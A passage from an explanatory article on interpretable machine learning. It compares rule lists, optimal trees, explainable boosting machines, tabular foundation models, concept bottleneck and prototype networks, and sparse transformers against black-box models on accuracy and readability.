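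The researchers also tested the method on a problem with a known answer, deciding whether X had won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. The rule list found the eight ways to get three in a row and classified every game correctly. The random forest and the support vector machine reached 99% accuracy, logistic regression 98%, C5.0 94% and CART 90%. However, the researchers had set λ to 8, the number of winning lines, and η to 3, the number of squares in each line. The test therefore shows only that the search can find a perfect list when the prior points to the right size.

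### Was it "on par"?

The paper's abstract describes the accuracy of Bayesian Rule Lists as on par with the top algorithms. This is true of the version that matches the random forest's accuracy, but that version averages the predictions of all the sampled lists, and Letham and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer interpretable. They suggest showing users a few of the lists as example explanations, which would make it similar to a black box with post-hoc explanations.

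The single list, which is the readable version, scored 0.018 below the forest. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one who had a stroke and one who didn't, the forest would order about 18 more pairs correctly. The body of the paper describes the list as "not substantially worse" than the forest and logistic regression, a more careful claim than the abstract's. That seems fair for the full data, but the list also trailed by 0.017 among women and 0.035 among men, so the deficit is probably real.

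The result for men is a little surprising because they were the smaller group, and scarce data should favor simple models. But a random forest and an average of many lists both pool many models, which also limits overfitting, and a single list lacks this protection. The variation between folds was large here, so this is only a possible explanation.

A more likely reason for the overall gap is that a seven-line list can give only seven scores. All patients on the same line tie, and the AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. By the rough count above, patients on lines 6 and 7 had about a third of all strokes. A forest can rank the patients within those lines by their other conditions. A longer list could do some of this too, but the researchers set the prior to match the complexity of CHADS2 rather than to maximize AUC.

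Logistic regression beat the single list by 0.011 and took three seconds to train, compared with 21 minutes for the rule lists and over 11 hours for the forest. Letham and colleagues did not count it as interpretable, though Rudin later named it alongside rule lists as an alternative to black boxes. Whether it is interpretable depends on how many factors kept a nonzero weight, which the results don't include. A doctor could read a model with 15 factors as a scorecard, but one with 800 would fail Lipton's test, which requires a person to be able to step through every calculation.

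### From strokes to other fields

Results from one medical database can show that a short rule list is sometimes almost as accurate as a random forest, but not how often. This database also suited the method because every column had a clear medical meaning and one strong predictor, a history of stroke, could be stated in a short rule.

Security data, such as a table of logins, can resemble the stroke data, but attacks are usually much rarer than strokes were in this study, which makes mining for frequent conditions risky. If a condition must appear in 10% of past attacks to become a candidate, a technique used in 2% of them may never get a rule. Intruders can also learn to avoid a published rule, while patients have no reason to.

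*Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) provides some evidence from other fields. It kept the 2015 posterior but rewrote the search to run over 100 times faster, and tested the method on six public data sets. On census data for 45,121 people, the list predicted who earns over $50,000 only slightly worse than several black boxes did, and took 18 seconds to build. But the list printed for this task has 18 rules before its final line, which is long for a model meant to be readable. On mushroom data, a list of eight rules separated edible from poisonous species without error.

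Yang and colleagues also found that the lists generally differed from fold to fold, though they often used similar rules. In tic-tac-toe, one fold produced a list of X's eight winning lines and another produced a list of O's. The stroke lists varied less and had much overlap between folds. The 2013 version used a different prior and produced a slightly different list, with an age cutoff of 60 instead of 70. Its AUC was 0.750.

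The researchers judged interpretability by the model's form and length, and did not have doctors use the lists in any of these experiments. The results therefore bear on the accuracy claim but do not test the decision claim.

### Lists and trees with a proof of optimality

A random search can't tell its user whether it missed a better list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, removed this doubt for some problems with an algorithm called CORELS. It looks for the list that minimizes

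R(d) = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule, so at λ = 0.01, a rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding.

With 122 candidate conditions there are about 25 billion ordered lists of five rules, so CORELS has to rule out most of them without checking each one. It can do this because later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose λ is 0.005 and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of cases, so its R is 0.350. Another list starts with two rules that already misclassify 34.5% of all cases. However it continues, its R will be at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS drops every list that starts this way. When several lists contain the same rules in different orders, it keeps only the best order. Once it has checked or ruled out every list, the best one found is provably optimal.

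Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 people from the Florida data behind the COMPAS debate. Its short rule lists predicted new charges within two years with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. CORELS, a random forest and the seven other methods in the comparison showed no statistically significant differences. All of them were wrong about a third of the time, so this is the kind of noisy problem where simple models should do well, according to Rudin's theory. CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about 10 minutes.

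The proof covers only the training data and the candidate conditions that the user supplies. A different kind of readable model might do better, and an optimal list can still overfit. CORELS also counts only errors, which is a problem when positive cases are rare. In records of New York police stops, officers found a weapon in only about 3% of searches, so the researchers had to rebalance the training data to get useful lists. Those lists detected at least 40% of the weapons on average while flagging well under a quarter of the stops.

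Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) addressed this limitation in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, which moved from rule lists to decision trees. Their algorithm, GOSDT, adds a penalty λ for each leaf and lets the user choose what to optimize. The options include errors weighted by their seriousness, AUC, and a partial AUC that counts only the top of the ranking, where false positives are still few. Partial AUC would suit a SOC that can investigate only a few alerts a day.

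There are far more trees than lists of the same depth, so GOSDT reuses solutions to parts of the problem. The best tree for a group of cases consists of one split and the best tree for each side of it, so if two different series of questions lead to the same group, GOSDT solves that group only once. It also considers every possible cutoff for a numeric column. Some earlier methods skipped cutoffs between neighboring cases with the same label, and Lin and colleagues constructed an example where this shortcut lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

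Dataset size still limited these methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning* estimated in 2021 that the best of them could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no columns in about 10 minutes, but the stroke data had thousands of columns. One way to speed up the search is to guide it with a black-box model. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) did this for GOSDT, using 40 boosted one-split trees. On the COMPAS and loan data, the guided version was about as accurate on new cases as a commercial tree optimizer and generally reached that accuracy sooner.

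Other researchers have used *falling rule lists*, in which the risk must decrease from each line to the next, so the most urgent cases are always at the top. The stroke list does not meet this requirement, because line 5 carries a slightly higher risk than line 4, and the last line a higher risk than the one before it. *Falling Trees* (2026) includes a procedure that searches for one near-optimal falling rule list, then keeps sampling to build an approximate Rashomon set (a collection of many good lists) around it.

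## Benchmarks on tables of data

Researchers test many kinds of model on many tables of data to see how often readable models match the accuracy of black boxes. In several of these comparisons, the best-performing readable model is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). An EBM has many more parts than a short rule list, but it combines them only by addition.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

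An EBM is a generalized additive model, the kind that adds up scores from learned curves, with extra scores for a few pairs of inputs. If p is the probability that a login is hostile, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a baseline, fᵢ is the curve for column i, and fᵢⱼ is a grid of scores for columns i and j together. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises as p rises. In regression, where the model predicts a number such as a price, the left side is usually that number.

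Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the current errors using only the first column, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that column's curve. It then does the same for each of the other columns in turn, and usually repeats this for thousands of rounds. Because each tree uses only one column, the trees for each column add up to a single curve. The algorithm then looks for the pairs of columns that would remove most of the remaining error and fits their grids in a similar way.

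For a night-time login, the scores might be:

| Part of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 |
| New country | +2.3 |
| New device | +1.2 |
| 3 a.m. | +0.4 |
| New country and new device together | +1.5 |
| Total | +1.4 |

A total of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), or 0.80. Without the score for the pair, the probability would be 0.48. This explanation lists the combination of country and device on its own line, whereas SHAP would divide its score between the two. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell calls such explanations exact, since they consist of the same numbers that the model adds up.

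An analyst can easily check one login this way. Reading the whole model takes longer because a table with 30 columns produces 30 curves plus the grids. A person can inspect any one curve to see, for example, whether risk rises with the number of failed attempts. But they probably can't keep all the curves in mind.

### Which readable model predicts best

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of interpretable models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used only real-world data sets, testing nine regression methods on 137 and seven classification methods on 79. The paper advertises 16 methods, but it counts four of them twice, including the EBM, because they were tested on both tasks, so there are 12 different methods. The researchers tuned every method separately on each data set, which took more than 700,000 training runs.

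In regression, the EBM had the best average rank. The next best were symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), polynomial regression, and IGANN (an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks). Single decision trees and plain linear models did worse. This order largely held when the researchers tested the models on a range of outcome values they had left out of the training data.

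For classification, by contrast, most methods were too close to rank, though the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from properties of the table, such as its size and how much the classes overlapped. This worked fairly well for regression and almost never for classification. Scoring logins is a classification task, so a SOC would have to try several readable models on its own data.

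Some of the methods that aim for compact models were slow to train. GOSDT, the optimal tree algorithm described earlier, took about 100 times as long as an ordinary decision tree. Its trees were much smaller but predicted no better, and perhaps slightly worse. This weakens Rudin's argument that methods like CART give trees a bad reputation a little, because on these data sets the better search mainly made the trees smaller. But LASSO, which makes linear models sparse by dropping columns from the equation, was among the fastest methods.

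The study included no black-box models, so it ranks readable models against each other and does not measure the trade-off between readability and accuracy.

### Readable models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested the trade-off in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* by comparing seven generalized additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets, using 68,500 model runs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) give the breakdown in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Half of the data sets were for classification and half for regression. Two of the alternatives, linear models and decision trees, were also interpretable. The five black boxes were random forests, two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two neural networks.

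Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. A strict trade-off would mean that readable models always predict worse than black boxes, so a few ties are enough to disprove it. Black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average, and much more accurate on some tables. The researchers judged readability by inspecting the models' plots for properties such as smoothness and sparsity, which is a reasonable check but doesn't show that users understand the plots.

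A broader systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), collected 143 papers with 430 data sets and found that neither method consistently did better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more columns, though their advantage shrank over the years. This fits the earlier argument about overfitting.

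The best-known contest used the loan data described earlier. FICO, the credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box that predicts which applicants will default, and then to explain it. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organizers assumed that readable models could not be as accurate. Rudin's team entered its readable model with ten subscores, and it was as accurate as the best black boxes.

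The team later used the FastSparse algorithm to build a simpler model for the same data. Rudin's *Many Good Models Leads To…* shows the entire model, a set of additive scores, on one slide. The model took 3.85 seconds to train and reached 72.35% accuracy and an AUC of 0.791 on test data, compared with 73% and 0.80 for the best black boxes. The accuracy gap, about 0.65 points, is smaller than the reported variation of 1.24 points. The AUC gap means that the best black box would correctly order about nine more pairs of applicants out of every 1,000. A loan officer could plausibly read this model and work out a score by hand.

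The two black-box figures come from different models. Boosted trees had the best accuracy, and a neural network had the best AUC. All the good models misclassified more than a quarter of the applicants, so the contest is weaker evidence about tables where good models make few errors.

### Tabular foundation models

None of those black boxes was a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network that developers train once and then apply to new tables without further training. TabPFN, released in 2022, was the first of the current kind, and TabICL is a later one designed for larger tables.

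These models typically learn from artificial tables. In *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a program draws a random network of causes and effects, fills it with random functions, and runs data through it. It then turns some of the variables into columns and one into the outcome. The neural network is given some rows with their outcomes and has to predict the outcomes of the rest. After training on a huge number of such tables, it can take 10,000 labeled logins and a new one, and output the probability that the new one is hostile without changing its weights. This is called *in-context learning*, because the labeled rows serve as context.

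Nobody can follow this calculation by hand. In TabICL's second version, early layers mix the columns and compress each row into a list of numbers, then a dozen layers of the main network process those lists. Each prediction can also depend on all the labeled rows.

The first TabPFN handled only about 1,000 rows. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) calls it clunky but a proof of concept, and says serious contenders arrived in early 2025. Foundation models improved quickly on TabArena, a continually updated leaderboard. In the launch results, reported in *TabArena* (2025), the second version of TabPFN ranked behind LightGBM, a popular kind of boosted trees. By the end of October 2026, foundation models held all the top places.

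TabArena uses 51 data sets. According to *Position* (2026), it measures AUC on the 30 with two classes, and other measures of error on the 8 with more classes and the 13 for regression. It combines the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means about ten expected wins for each loss. The ratings below are from the tables that Cheng and colleagues published:

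| Model | All 51 data sets | Classification | Regression | Distance from best, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 9.2% |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 1,561 | 1,571 | 1,688 | 14.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 25.0% |
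| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1% |

The last four rows show tuned models that blend several settings. A blend of EBMs is harder to read than a single EBM. The tuned EBM without blending has a slightly lower overall rating of 1,220.

The EBM is ahead of the random forest, the black box that narrowly beat the single rule list in the stroke study. It should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of the data sets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. The EBM trails LightGBM by much more in regression than in classification, even though regression is where it clearly led the other readable models in the study by Billa and colleagues.

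Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model that often loses by very little can have a much lower rating. The last column takes size into account. It gives what evaluma's *Distance from the Best* calls improvability, the average percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best model on each data set. Suppose the EBM has an AUC of 0.900 on some table, so that it orders 10% of pairs wrongly. If that table were typical, LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.903 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.917. This rough conversion suggests that in classification the gap between the EBM and boosted trees is tiny, but the gap between the EBM and the best foundation models, which would order about a sixth fewer pairs wrongly, is large enough to matter.

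The newest black-box models have reopened the gap with interpretable models, and it is growing. On the June 2026 leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the best single model was about 400 points ahead of the EBM. By the end of October, its lead was about 700 points.

Most tables in TabArena have fewer than 10,000 rows, and foundation models may have a smaller lead on other data. Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, which has 142 data sets, more of them large, and includes tests on later time periods or new groups. In classification, Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on about 82% of those data sets, compared with 95% on TabArena. The BeyondArena results do not include an EBM.

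### Readable versions of the new models

Some researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of foundation models while making part of the calculation readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of TabICL with a weighted average. Their method, KernelICL, predicts

ŷ(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

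where each y is the known label of a past case, 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless, and the weights sum to 1. If two hostile logins have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a harmless one has 0.2, the new login scores 0.80. In most versions the weights depend on how close the cases are in TabICL's internal representation, with closer cases counting for more. In tests on 55 data sets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models.

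If a few past logins carry most of the weight, an analyst could open them and check whether they really resemble the new one, but nobody will read 2,000 logins if the weight is spread across them all. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread and let the user narrow it, but they describe a trade-off between accuracy and ease of inspection. The analyst also can't see why the network treats two logins as similar, so by the strict definition only KernelICL's last step is interpretable.

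A local-linear method from October 2026 gives reasons in terms of columns instead of past cases. It is called TICL³, and Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, describe how it works:

1. TICL³ runs TabICLv2 on the training data and fits one linear equation to its predictions.
2. For each new case, it finds the training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly.
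3. It fits a second linear equation to the errors that the first equation makes on those neighbors.
4. It adds the two equations together and uses the result to score the new case.

For example, if the general equation adds 0.30 for a new country and the local correction adds 0.15, the new country contributes 0.45 to this login's score. Unlike LIME's linear model, the combined equation makes the prediction, so the explanation always matches the prediction.

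Across 386 classification tests, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266 (69%). A person could read the equation for one login if it had few columns, but the next login has a different equation, so a SOC has no single model to review in advance. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not explain how the columns affected the choice of neighbors or the fitted coefficients. An analyst can therefore check the arithmetic but can't tell why this equation was the right one to use.

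### What the averages hide

How far a readable model trails a black box varies greatly from table to table. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested logistic regression, decision trees and several black boxes on seven data sets. They used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses and counts every class equally. The better of the two simple models trailed XGBoost by 0.06 on average. On a set of 1,000 credit applicants, the gap was only 0.015, and logistic regression beat the random forest. On a data set of hand gestures, the gap was 0.19, with the simple model scoring 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. XGBoost also made many errors on the gestures, so a black box's high error rate alone doesn't mean that a simple model will be good enough.

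Their own model, XNNTab, nearly closed the gap on gestures with a score of 0.634. It is a neural network whose last step adds up learned features, and a separate algorithm describes each feature with a short rule. Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable, but it is hard to accept that this holds for all seven data sets, because a decision about types of forest involved 115 active features on average, compared with about three for spam. The rules also describe the features only partly. On the spam data, each rule covered between 31% and 56% of the cases that strongly activated its feature.

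Results on random splits of the data may not carry over to cases unlike those in the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions of cases from 40 regression data sets and tested models on the missing regions. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM did, which suggests that smooth curves may help on unfamiliar cases, although the comparison involved only one black box. However, their model starts with a term for every pair of columns, or 435 pairs for a table with 30 columns, so it may be much harder to read than an EBM with a few pairs.

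The choice of metric can matter more than any of the gaps in the table above, because an average AUC doesn't show how many intrusions a SOC would find by checking only the top-ranked logins. Suppose 10 of 10,000 logins are hostile. One model ranks nine of them first and the tenth last. Another ranks 999 harmless logins first, followed by all ten hostile ones. Both have an AUC of 0.90, but a team that checks only the top ten logins finds nine intrusions with the first model and none with the second.

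Who runs the comparison also matters. KernelICL, TICL³ and XNNTab were all tested by their own developers, and Elhadri and colleagues took some of their rivals' scores from papers that had split the data differently. IGANN's developers found that it could beat the EBM, especially on small tables. Billa and colleagues often found the reverse and traced the difference to the earlier study's settings, which kept the EBM from using pairs of columns. Mathias Kraus, one of IGANN's developers, also co-wrote the study by Kruschel and colleagues that rated IGANN among the best additive models.

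Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, points out that 76% to 97% of the variation in relative performance in the systematic review was between papers, depending on the metric. The blog attributes this to the research teams, which is probably too strong. Each paper also had its own data sets and field of application, and the percentage doesn't separate these from how carefully a team tuned each model.

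## Images, text and language models

The tables in those benchmarks have columns, such as income or number of failed logins, that a rule can use directly. A photograph has only pixels, and the same pixel may show part of a wing in one photo and sky in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, even though the bird is the same. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, the bird is a crow" therefore fails on most new photos. Files have a similar problem because one extra byte near the start moves every later byte to a new position. Words do have meanings, but these can change with context, as when "suspended" follows "not" in an email.

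Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* that single pixels don't explain why a model made its decision. A linear model with one weight per pixel is therefore hard to interpret, even though its arithmetic is simple.

Neural networks avoid this by learning their own features. In an image network, early layers typically respond to edges and patches of color, and later layers combine these into shapes and parts of objects. But these features are long lists of numbers without names. To make the network readable, researchers have to tie the features to something a person recognizes or make the calculation simple enough to follow.

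### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is a neural network that gives each concept a score, and f is a smaller model that turns the scores into an answer. A person may be able to read f, but g is still a black box. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer.

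Koh and colleagues trained these models in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts, and in the sequential version it learns from the concepts that g predicts. The joint version trains both parts at once to minimize

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

With a small λ, the network can distort the concepts if that improves the answer.

The researchers used two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photos using 112 concepts. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on a four-level scale. Lower is better in both columns.

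| Model | Knee grading error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee x-rays. Radiologists use these same concepts when they assign the grade, so an x-ray probably contains little other information about it. The extra labels also helped. The network in the last row learned to predict the concepts as a side task but did not have to base its answer on them, and it did almost as well as the best bottlenecks. For the knees, f was a small neural network, so a doctor could see the ten concept scores but could not easily follow how the model combined them.

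On the birds, the joint bottleneck made 2.4 points more errors than the standard network, and the sequential one made 6.8 points more.

### How a bottleneck loses accuracy, or hides the loss

To see how accuracy is lost, suppose there are four equally common species and the only named concepts are "red wing" and "curved beak".

| Species | Red wing | Curved beak | Long tail (not a named concept) |
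|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | No |

If the bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept, the model can identify C and D but cannot distinguish A from B, so its accuracy is at most 75%. An unrestricted network could use the tail to reach 100%. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls this limit a key downside of concept bottlenecks.

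Now suppose the bottleneck passes on scores between 0 and 1, and joint training rewards the network for predicting the correct species. The network might learn to give "red wing" a score of 0.97 when the tail is long and 0.93 when it is short. The final step can then separate species A from species B with a cutoff of 0.95, and the model is right every time. Its concept predictions also look perfect, since both scores count as "yes". But the wing score now contains information about the tail, an effect researchers call *leakage*.

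Leakage can also make a correct edit produce a wrong answer. Suppose a birdwatcher checks a photo of species B, sees that the wing is definitely red, and raises the model's score for "red wing" from 0.93 to 1. The model then changes its answer from B to A.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage using the same bird photos. They first trained classifiers on the concepts that an annotator had marked in each photo. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models are reported to exceed 70%. A concept model could exceed 37.5% without leakage, because the labels came from one annotator per photo and contain mistakes, and because a network may pick up differences of degree that yes/no labels leave out. But the gap is too large to assume, without checking, that the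 concepts account for it.

The researchers then tried to recover each model's answers from the concept scores it displays. They tested a joint bottleneck and a *concept embedding model*, which gives each concept a list of numbers in addition to its score and can use those lists in its answer. The accuracies for models trained on the photo-by-photo labels were:

| Source of the species prediction | Joint bottleneck | Concept embedding model |
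|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Its concept scores | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| Its concept scores, rounded to yes or no | 52.1% | 38.8% |

About 15 points of the concept embedding model's accuracy came from information that its scores don't show, and another 13 came from fine differences between scores, like the 0.97 and 0.93 in the example. Without either, the model was about as accurate as predictions made from the annotators' concepts alone.

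The usual way of labeling these photos makes leakage easier. Koh and colleagues gave all photos of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so a crow is labeled as having black wings even in a photo where they are hidden. These labels match the labels given to individual photos only about 82% of the time. A model can get every majority-vote label right by recognizing the species and outputting that species' concepts, without using the wings in the photo. Rounding the scores doesn't fix this, because the full set of concepts still identifies the species.

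Saralajew and colleagues also built a model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Its scores could be used to predict the species with 43% accuracy, compared with 72% for a similar model that could use the whole image. When trained on the species-wide labels, even this model often scored wing and tail concepts from the bird's head. In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. The blurring changed the concept embedding model's species prediction in 19% of cases. But it lowered the model's score for that concept by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores would have given a person little idea why the prediction changed.

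Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need leaked information to be accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete. But the named concepts are then only part of the reason for its answer.

### Attempts to close the gap

One remedy is to add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed features that go directly to the final step. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that this makes the model less interpretable, since part of each prediction no longer depends on the named concepts. Its method instead uses a black-box teacher model's predictions to help train the final step of the bottleneck.

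Another approach penalizes the network for passing on more information than the concepts require. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained with this penalty identified species in the bird photos more accurately than other bottleneck models, and their concept accuracy was about the same or higher. Reducing leakage therefore doesn't have to lower a bottleneck model's accuracy, though this comparison doesn't include an unrestricted network.

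The gap nearly vanished in a study that let the concepts come from the network itself. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start with a large network whose weights they keep fixed. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's features as a long list of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. Their method then works as follows:

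1. They train a small black-box classifier, the teacher, on the fixed network's features.
2. They find the cases where a simple model built on the concepts chosen so far differs most from the teacher.
3. They add the candidate concept that best accounts for the remaining difference, and repeat the search.
4. They retrain the simple model so that it also works with only the first few concepts on the list.
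5. They name the chosen concepts, mostly by automated tests.

On six image data sets, the resulting models used 145 concepts on average and were 0.4 points less accurate than their teachers. On news articles, a model with about 94 concepts was 90.4% accurate, 0.2 points below its teacher. On sentences from medical abstracts, a model with 100 concepts was 76.0% accurate, about the same as its teacher. The models need few concepts for easy cases. One was over 90% confident about a photo of a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to become 95% confident about a polar bear.

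This result is much better than the bird comparison, but the black box it matches is only a small classifier on top of the fixed network. The experiment shows that little accuracy is lost in the last step, but it doesn't compare the model with an unrestricted network trained from start to finish. A person also still can't follow how the fixed network detects a concept. Stammer and colleagues warn that their model will copy any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on, although a short list of concepts should make the shortcut easier to spot. On skin lesions, the most specialized of the image tasks, the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy.

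### Prototype networks

A *prototype network* explains its answer with examples instead of named concepts. During training, it stores features of small patches from the training photos, such as the striped wing of one woodpecker species. For a new photo, it measures how closely any patch resembles each stored one, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. If the new bird's wing has a similarity of 4 to the woodpecker's and the weight is 1.2, the wing adds 4.8 to the woodpecker score. Nobody has to label concepts, and a person can compare the two patches by eye.

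Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They built prototype versions of several standard image networks, which were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals at identifying birds.

The weak point of a prototype network is its similarity score. Like KernelICL, which compares a new login with past ones, the network shows which cases it treats as similar but not why. The match might depend on color, texture or something a person wouldn't notice. The highlighted patch can also be misleading because, as Saralajew and colleagues note, a position in a deep network's features need not correspond to the same position in the photo. A "wing" match may therefore draw on information from the head or the background.

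### Language models with readable parts

Rudin told AIhub that researchers can't yet build interpretable language models, because it isn't clear what "interpretable" would mean for one. A rule list for strokes is used for one task, and a person can check the whole list, but a language model might write code, summarize a contract and translate a poem. Someone could reasonably want to follow every calculation, know which concepts affected a sentence, or predict when the model will fail.

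OpenAI built weight-sparse transformers to try to make the calculations themselves readable. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary models as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights were not zero.

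The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

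1. In an early layer, one signal turns on at any quotation mark. A second signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

A person can check every step of this. Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. A model detected nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They realized that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did get long nested lists wrong. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model also revealed something about ordinary models.

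The main drawback of sparse models is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, a model with sparser weights is easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger sparse models improve on both interpretability and prediction, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems. Interpretation is also slow. The team chose three circuits that looked simple, and studying each by hand took a researcher about a day.

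In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated part of this work. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". They counted a rule only if it reliably held on new text. By this test, they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a later one trained on simple stories. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%.

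Sparse training helps a lot, but about 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the better model remained unexplained. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a person would still have to work out what it does. The later sparse model, by Drori (2026), combines a sparse core with an ordinary output layer and loses less predictive ability than a fully sparse model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a concept bottleneck to text. Its training method labels text with concepts and routes the model's predictions through them, so that each concept's contribution to the next word can be read from the calculation. It also trains the model on partly masked inputs. This makes many feature attribution methods more reliable, because they remove a word to see how the output changes, and the result can mislead if the model has never processed text with gaps. However,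 even an exact contribution from a concept called "legal language" is informative only if the concept's score tracks legal language, and the scores in the bird models often didn't track the concepts they were named for.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can also generate an explanation of its answer in ordinary sentences. For the night-time login, it might write that it recommends escalation because the country and device are both new. This is easier to read than any circuit, but it is an output of the model, not a record of its calculation. An explanation written after the answer is a kind of post-hoc explanation. Many models write out their reasoning first, and this text can affect the answer because the model computes each new word from the words before it. But other information in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

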